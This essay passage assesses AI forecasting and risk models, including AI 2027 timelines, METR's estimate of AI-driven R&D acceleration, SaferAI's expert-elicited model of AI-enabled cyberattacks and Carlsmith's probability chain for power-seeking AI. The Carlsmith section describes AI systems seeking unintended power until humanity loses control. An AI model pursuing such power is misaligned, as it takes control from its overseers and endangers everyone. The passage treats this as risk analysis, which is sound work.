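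Success on these tests may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would be about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by roughly 18 months. Forecasts would then need a serious correction, but the trend would still hold. However, Naam found that the gap grew between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened far more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But if the gap keeps growing, modellers cannot use the benchmark to predict when coding will be automated, however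 accurately METR measures performance on it.

### The dispute over the original *AI 2027* model

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of *AI 2027*'s timelines model in June 2025. One target was a curve on which the time horizon grew faster than exponentially. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The doubling times add up to a finite total:

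4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, so replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds would not change the date. The curve also reduced the effect of disagreements between the forecasters. One thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten working years, while another thought six weeks was enough. Those thresholds are about 28 months apart with a constant doubling time, but only about 8 months apart on the accelerating curve.

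titotal also complained that the modellers had fixed the 10% figure without justifying it or allowing for uncertainty, although few parameters mattered more, and that they had hardly tested the model against data. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the modellers thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They had a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

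That argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, so titotal was right that the 10% figure needed more support. The data available at the time didn't provide that support. METR had found that an exponential fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The doubling time has since roughly halved, which is better evidence of acceleration, but growth could also have switched once to a faster constant rate.

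The outcome so far can't settle the dispute. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model. But after one year, the accelerating curve is only about 20% above an exponential that starts with the same doubling time, which is well within measurement uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admit that the curve they originally published was drawn wrongly, and that progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on that curve.

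### The simple model of August 2026

By August 2026 the group had come to prefer a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people strongly disagree about how far the time-horizon trend will accelerate.

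An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. The simple version of their model assumes that this grows exponentially and needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

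4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
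| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

These values all come from evidence or estimates that Lifland and colleagues discuss. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate it. The range from 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a METR study and is probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The date moves by more than two and a half years depending on which evidence the modeller believes, even if the assumed future trend stays the same. A better measurement of current uplift would therefore improve the forecast more than agreement on the threshold would.

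The doubling time has similar problems. In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest AI system in the survey was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

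The full AI Futures Model can use time horizons, coding uplift or the revenue of the leading AI company to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. In August all three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods use the same projections of effective compute and the forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgement, with their existing beliefs in mind.

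### How the forecasts have done

*AI 2027* contained enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real progress on each metric with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The estimated speedup of AI software research and development as a whole was also lower than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting speedup.

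By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. These figures depend on how the graders combine different kinds of predictions. In February, averaging over categories gave 58–66%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The graders were also assessing their own work, though they published the individual predictions and results. *AI 2027* seems to have got the direction and rough speed of progress right but to have been somewhat too fast, which is a good result for its first year. Its most distinctive claim is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does the research, and little of that acceleration was due in the first year.

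The forecasts for the Automated Coder have been less steady than the grades. The December 2025 model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the original model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their medians earlier by a year or more in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and moved them earlier again in August.

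| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Modest changes to the inputs caused the April shift. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 to 4 months, which over ten doublings brings the date forward by 15 months. He also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had performed strongly. At the new doubling time, this brings the date forward by another six months.

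The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, while Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030. No result in 2026 could have contradicted either forecast. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts every few months and keeping the old versions, whereas IAM teams took most of a decade to replace the SSP scenarios. But frequent revision makes the latest forecast look better than it would if the group had to stand by it for years.

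### The surprise of November 2026

The AI Futures Model also projects how much AI speeds up AI progress overall, and evidence to test this projection soon followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unusual access to the company to estimate how fast its research was advancing. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

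METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (on a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Making employees 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because they would still have to wait for chips and experiments. This estimate put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

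Either the forecast was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. The estimate deserves caution because it is based on one company over a short period. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the overall acceleration is only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2. Outsiders cannot check which figure is closer to the truth, whereas they could check the Uzbek data behind the withdrawn estimate of climate damage.

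If the estimate is right, the model's error was in the research feedback, which its authors had weakened in December 2025. Lifland and colleagues examined changes to the model's parameters and structure but could not establish the cause.

They nevertheless changed their forecasts substantially. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One method kept the existing model but used only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, giving a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs also to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 moved the median later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

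Climate researchers similarly screened out CMIP6 models whose sensitivity did not fit the evidence, but they had decades of temperature records to use. The AI forecasters selected runs from an extreme part of the model's range based on one or two uncertain estimates. Those runs also have unusually strong feedback, so an overestimate of today's acceleration would lead to a larger error in the projected acceleration.

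Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extended the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and still reached a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is useful support because it does not depend on the feedback growing stronger. But several methods used METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Why small changes move the dates by years

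GATE's equation for software efficiency can show how much depends on the feedback. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to efficiency S. Substituting S for R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − φ)

If λ is larger than φ, each improvement more than makes up for the next one being harder to find, and growth accelerates. If φ is larger, growth slows down. The table assumes that efficiency initially doubles every year and shows how long a thousandfold improvement would take.

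| λ − φ | Years to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 33 |
| −0.1 | 14 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 4 |

All five rows begin at the same rate, so a modeller cannot use today's rate of progress to determine which one is right. Real AI development has constraints that this example leaves out, including the supply of chips and the time needed for training. These would lengthen the shorter times, but the results would still be sensitive to the feedback.

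Solar power has a feedback loop too, but under Wright's law the loop weakens once demand stops growing quickly. Halving the learning rate from 20% to 10% greatly changes the projected price, but not whether progress speeds up or slows down. Solar forecasters could also estimate learning rates from the histories of dozens of other technologies, while AI forecasters have no earlier case of a technology that took over its own research.

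In climate models, conservation of energy also stops errors in forcing from growing into larger errors in warming. AI capability models have no equivalent constraint at the levels of computing that matter. GATE includes a physical limit on computing, based on 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, but reaching that limit would take several quadrillion Nvidia H100 chips at current efficiency.

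Modellers underestimated progress in solar power so consistently that a reader could have corrected for it by assuming costs would fall faster than projected. Readers can't correct the AI forecasts in the same way, because *AI 2027* overestimated progress in its first year and its authors' next model appears to have underestimated it.

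## AI harm models: from capability to expected damage

AI harm models are meant to estimate how much harm new AI systems will do, which even a correct forecast of AI progress does not show. Damage functions serve the same purpose for warming. Some AI harm models multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the loss from each success. Others multiply the probabilities of a series of events that would end in catastrophe.

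### Attempts, success and loss

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a detailed method for modelling attacks that use AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied them to criminal and state hacking. The basic formula is

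expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The researchers estimate each factor twice, first for attackers without useful AI and then for attackers who have it. The increase is called misuse uplift. The table shows an imaginary ransomware case, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of uplift |
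|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 220 | 1.1 | 12% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 14% | 1.4 | 43% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 | 12% |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $220 million | 2.2 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the expected loss more than doubles. The shares in the last column come from the logarithms of the multipliers, which is also how Murray and colleagues divide up the uplift. Errors also multiply, as they do in the Kaya identity, so an expert who overestimates all four multipliers by 20% will roughly double the estimated loss.

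### How the cyber study worked

**Choosing scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Attackers range from level 1 (an amateur with up to $1,000) through level 3 (about ten professionals with up to $1 million) to level 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The researchers narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine after consulting four cybersecurity experts.

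| Attacker level | Target | Attack | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Small organisations with valuable data | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| 3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Overloading online services | Higher |
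| 3 | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 | Governments and defence firms | Espionage | Lower |

The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, which partly explains why the estimated risk increased in most of them. They also favoured familiar attacks, which leaves out any that AI might make possible for the first time.

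To build the models, the researchers broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They kept only the steps whose failure would stop the attack, so an attack's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded. With five steps that each succeed 63% of the time, 10% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 70%, 17% of attacks succeed.

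To estimate the risk that ransomware would pose to small firms without AI, the researchers assumed 700 affiliates, which are crews that rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, then estimated how many of those gangs target firms of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. That left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

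The researchers assumed 200 attempts per gang per year, based on thin evidence. Records of past attacks suggested three or four successes a year, which the researchers counted per person. With a 10% chance of success, a gang of ten would then make about 350 attempts. But some of those records count successes per affiliate, and in this model a whole gang is one affiliate, which would give only about 35 attempts. The researchers settled on 200 mainly because of a separate estimate of how many attacks ten people could manage. An error in the number of attempts changes the loss in dollars but not the uplift, provided AI multiplies the attempts by the same factor.

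Nobody has measured how much AI raises the chance of a real break-in, so the researchers used benchmark scores as indirect evidence. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing.

**Estimating misuse uplift.** The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine accepted. They estimated how likely a gang with full access to an AI system would be to succeed at a given step of an attack, given the hardest benchmark task the system could do. For ransomware against small firms, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of task difficulty. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest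 plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Between the two rounds, the experts discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

According to SaferAI's summary post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, doing this for one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. The human experts therefore estimated uplift only for ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

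**Combining the estimates.** In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each factor from its estimated range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This produces a range of losses instead of a single figure. It also handles lopsided ranges better than multiplying the best guesses. For example, if the number of gangs is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 40, the middle value is 10 but the average is 17. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert expects AI to help attackers a lot at several steps, those high estimates are combined in the same run.

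### What the study found

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, and rose further with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the largest contributor to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest in any. The reasons generated by the language model for this included the greater risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure.

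The two decreases are probably not real. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average even where its best guess hardly changed. The largest increase, for phishing, also has weak support, because it combines a language model's judgement with two benchmarks that do not test phishing.

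The researchers could compare the experts' estimates with the language model's only for ransomware against small firms. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the model's. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the model's estimates of the increase in risk there are far too low.

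The human estimates are not a firm standard either. One expert estimated that a factor would be only a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The average loss in the experts' estimates was also above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high estimates determined much of it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

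The results about individual steps may be more useful. In the same ransomware scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining administrator rights than at moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, they failed more often at moving between machines. A defender could use such a result to decide what to protect first, even if the estimate of total loss is wrong by a factor of ten.

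The study holds most of society's response fixed. Defences stay at their baseline level while attackers get better AI, and no factor represents AI used in defence. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which critics dispute. The threat of arrest limits the number of attempts, but police and lawmakers do not do more as losses grow. Insurance affects whether victims pay a ransom, but insurers never demand better security. The study also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI.

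### Asking for the total instead

A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that this multiplication helps, and suggested asking experts directly how much damage they expect from a given AI system. He argued that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, a detailed model obscures their disagreement through a structure the modeller chose. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that older research on expert judgement supports breaking questions up. But its researchers conceded that multiplying the answers might lose any accuracy gained this way, and they hope to try both approaches.

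In GovAI's July 2026 report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti broke down the risk from worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They also asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to estimate the overall risk. If AI made the rare exploits behind the worst worms widely available, the group's median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

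The most extreme cyberattacks are harder to model because nothing close to them has happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a report on the US power grid by Matthew van der Merwe, who defines a catastrophic attack as a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Estimating the chance of such an attack from past incidents is like estimating the damage from 6°C of warming from data on 1°C.

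### Comparing the models with real attacks

SaferAI has not yet tested its estimates against data on real incidents, but it has tested parts of the process. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities that an expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert read carefully and knew the field, but it does not test the estimates of uplift.

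The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives figures of 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses were about 4% of the total, which SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) puts at $20.877 billion. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that total losses rose by 26% in a year, or about $4.3 billion. Even if all the AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

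Misuse uplift is the difference between actual losses and what losses would have been if criminals had no AI. The $893 million figure does not measure this difference. It omits losses from the many victims who never report the crime or cannot tell that a voice or an email came from AI, and it includes losses from scams that would have worked without AI. Nobody can observe what losses would have been without AI, and estimates of economic damage from warming have the same problem.

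Ordinary fluctuation makes small effects hard to detect. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 3,727 data breaches in 2023, 3,204 in 2024 and nearly 4,000 in 2025. That is an increase of about 25% since 2024 but only 7% since 2023. The reported categories also don't match the scenarios well. Criminals who compromised business email accounts took more than $3 billion in 2025, but that figure includes attackers of every skill level, and SaferAI's phishing scenario covers only amateurs.

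Murray and colleagues propose better tests. They would like to publish predictions before experiments that compare how well people carry out cyberattacks with and without AI. They also suggest looking for effects large enough for security companies to notice. One of their models projects a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per gang once AI can do every BountyBench task. They write that if a model projected a tenfold increase in damage and damage did not change, that would be significant evidence against the model. But because the models assume fixed defences, the same result could also mean that defenders had improved.

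GovAI's worm forecast is specific enough to check, but a single year would be a weak test. If the tripling was from 5% to 15%, a year without a $10 billion worm would have a 95% chance under the first figure and 85% under the second, so it would be only slight evidence for the lower figure.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Modellers have no baseline number of attempts for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they instead list the events that would have to occur and estimate the probability of each, given the events before it. Murray and colleagues describe a short version by Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm results if they misuse it.

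The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report written in 2021 when Carlsmith was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power their makers never meant them to have and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

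| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
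| The problem grows until humanity as a whole permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, notes that a year later Carlsmith raised his estimate from roughly 5% to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probabilities of the six steps can produce such a shift. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives 13%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Progress in AI alone has less effect. If the first step were now certain, the total would be only about 8%, because the other five probabilities would be unchanged.

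The chain lets critics identify where they disagree. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith published reviews by superforecasters, along with the probabilities each gave. Other critics objected to the structure. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, later one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, argued that estimating the chance that everything goes wrong may bias people towards low estimates. He preferred to estimate the chance that the world reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. If reaching that state required five successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the overall chance would be only 33%. Consistent beliefs should give the same answer under both framings, but people who estimate one step at a time rarely check whether theirs do.

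Carlsmith's chain lets defenders' behaviour, law and the use of AI in defence change from today's level, and a forecaster has to allow for those changes when judging, for example, whether a problem that has already done enormous damage would keep growing. Insurance and liability could matter earlier, by making companies less willing to use unsafe systems. But the chain gives none of these its own number, so a reader cannot see or change how much response the 40% in the fifth step assumes. DICE similarly includes adaptation in its damage coefficient without showing it separately.

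### Whether such probabilities have a sound basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on numbers like Carlsmith's. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that forecasters can justify a probability in only a few ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

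Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, though nobody has seen one hit the Earth, by using physics and the record of small impacts to calculate how often large ones should arrive. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which there is no comparable theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

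They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it could take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

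That figure is so large mainly because rare events make up a tiny part of the test. Suppose judges looked only at 1,000 events that the second forecaster gave a 1% chance. About ten should happen if 1% is right, but only about five if the true probabilities average 0.5%, so the bias would begin to show. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the more serious difficulty, which is finding 1,000 rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe that a good record on them would be strong evidence of skill at forecasting one.

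Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy is less secure. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that anyone who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident about what would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

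SaferAI defends quantification by pointing to nuclear power. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. The study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that worried regulators. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. Later that year, the Three Mile Island accident began with the kind of minor events the study had identified. Writing down the assumptions had been useful even though the probabilities were doubtful.

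This is a good argument for the cyber models, which can start from real attacks and describe known steps. It is weaker for loss of control over AI, because nobody has a comparable list of parts that might fail. SaferAI's researchers seem to agree, since they describe their work on loss of control as more qualitative.

Better evidence about AI progress may not make the estimates converge. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which worried and sceptical forecasters examined why they disagreed. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects did not seem to be major reasons. The worried group's views depended more on AI safety research, while the sceptics' views depended more on whether AI would visibly seek power or lethal technologies would appear. The groups disagreed less about longer time horizons.

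Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, and climate modellers can define a world without climate policy. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy, so ordinary development can't be clearly separated from efforts to reduce risk. Carlsmith's 5% already includes whatever safety work he expected. To decide whether to require more safety work, a government would need at least two probabilities, one with the requirement and one without.

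## The dispute over adaptation and policy response in AI forecasts

Critics of AI forecasts object, much as Nordhaus did to models of resource collapse, that people notice a danger and act on it, so a model that leaves out their response will project too much harm. Neither SaferAI's cyber study nor Carlsmith's chain of probabilities shows how much people's responses would reduce the harm.

Critics could raise this objection only once there were models to criticise. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes a 2023 conversation in which the economist complained that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. He pointed out that climate change and COVID had many models that anyone could inspect.

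### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of the criticism in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from product development, adoption by individual people or firms, and spread through society. Capability models mainly cover invention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from deployment, which takes decades, so institutions would have time to adapt even if AI methods improved suddenly.

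"AI as Normal Technology" supports its case for slow adoption with evidence from earlier technologies and from settings where mistakes can cause serious harm. Electric power barely raised factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn faster. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

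On this view, slow diffusion also makes AI safer. Companies try a new system on unimportant work first, so one that follows instructions too literally will fail there before anyone trusts it with a power station. Regulators learn from early accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of limiting who can build powerful AI.

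Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that the argument from diffusion doesn't cover misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using AI. For misuse, they argue instead that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have become a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. A modeller who accepts both arguments would delay job losses by decades in the model, but not cyberattacks, and would need to estimate separately how well defenders keep up.

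Popular versions of the criticism are weaker. The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (2025) cites earlier predictions of doom that did not come true, including resource scarcity and nuclear winter, as evidence that human ingenuity will keep AI in check. The example of resource scarcity is fair. But scientists projected nuclear winter only as a result of nuclear war, which hasn't happened, so that forecast has not failed.

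### Adaptation as a neglected part of the plan

Some writers draw on climate policy to argue that people worried about AI neglect adaptation. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, recalls that the climate movement long treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, but had changed his mind by 2008. The essay suggests that work on AI models themselves is now crowding out other responses in the same way. *How Science Got Lost*, from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, adds that calls for more realistic climate baselines risked sounding complacent, which delayed the correction of those baselines. AI forecasters who add a human response to their models could also be suspected of complacency.

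*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what adapting to AI would involve and compares it with adapting to climate change. Changing which AI systems companies build or release corresponds to cutting emissions. Adaptation takes those systems as given and reduces the harm they do.

The framework follows a chain from an AI system's development, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. In its main example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees of an arms manufacturer into giving access to secret files. The table shows where adaptation could interrupt the chain.

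| Stage | In the example | Adaptation that could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal writes and sends the emails | Avoidance: the company makes staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the files | Defence: staff learn to spot such emails, and opening sensitive files needs a colleague's approval |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: the company has planted false documents among the real ones |

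Someone also has to decide on these measures. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and checks whether they worked. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

The framework helps a modeller see which responses are missing. SaferAI's formula, for example, includes the chance of success, which defence could lower, and the loss per success, which remedies could lower. But Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how much any measure would help or what it would cost. Researchers who study heat deaths could measure adaptation by comparing regions, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI.

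### What "as fast as is technically feasible" means

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues stated that the AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes, for example, a government slowing AI down. The group's supplementary material had previously implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Differences between the August medians and earlier ones may therefore reflect a change in the question as well as a change of opinion.

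Much like a no-policy baseline in climate modelling, the condition gives governments something to compare a policy with. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training runs, so a user can run it once without a limit on computing power and once with one. The difference between the two forecast dates estimates the delay the limit would cause.

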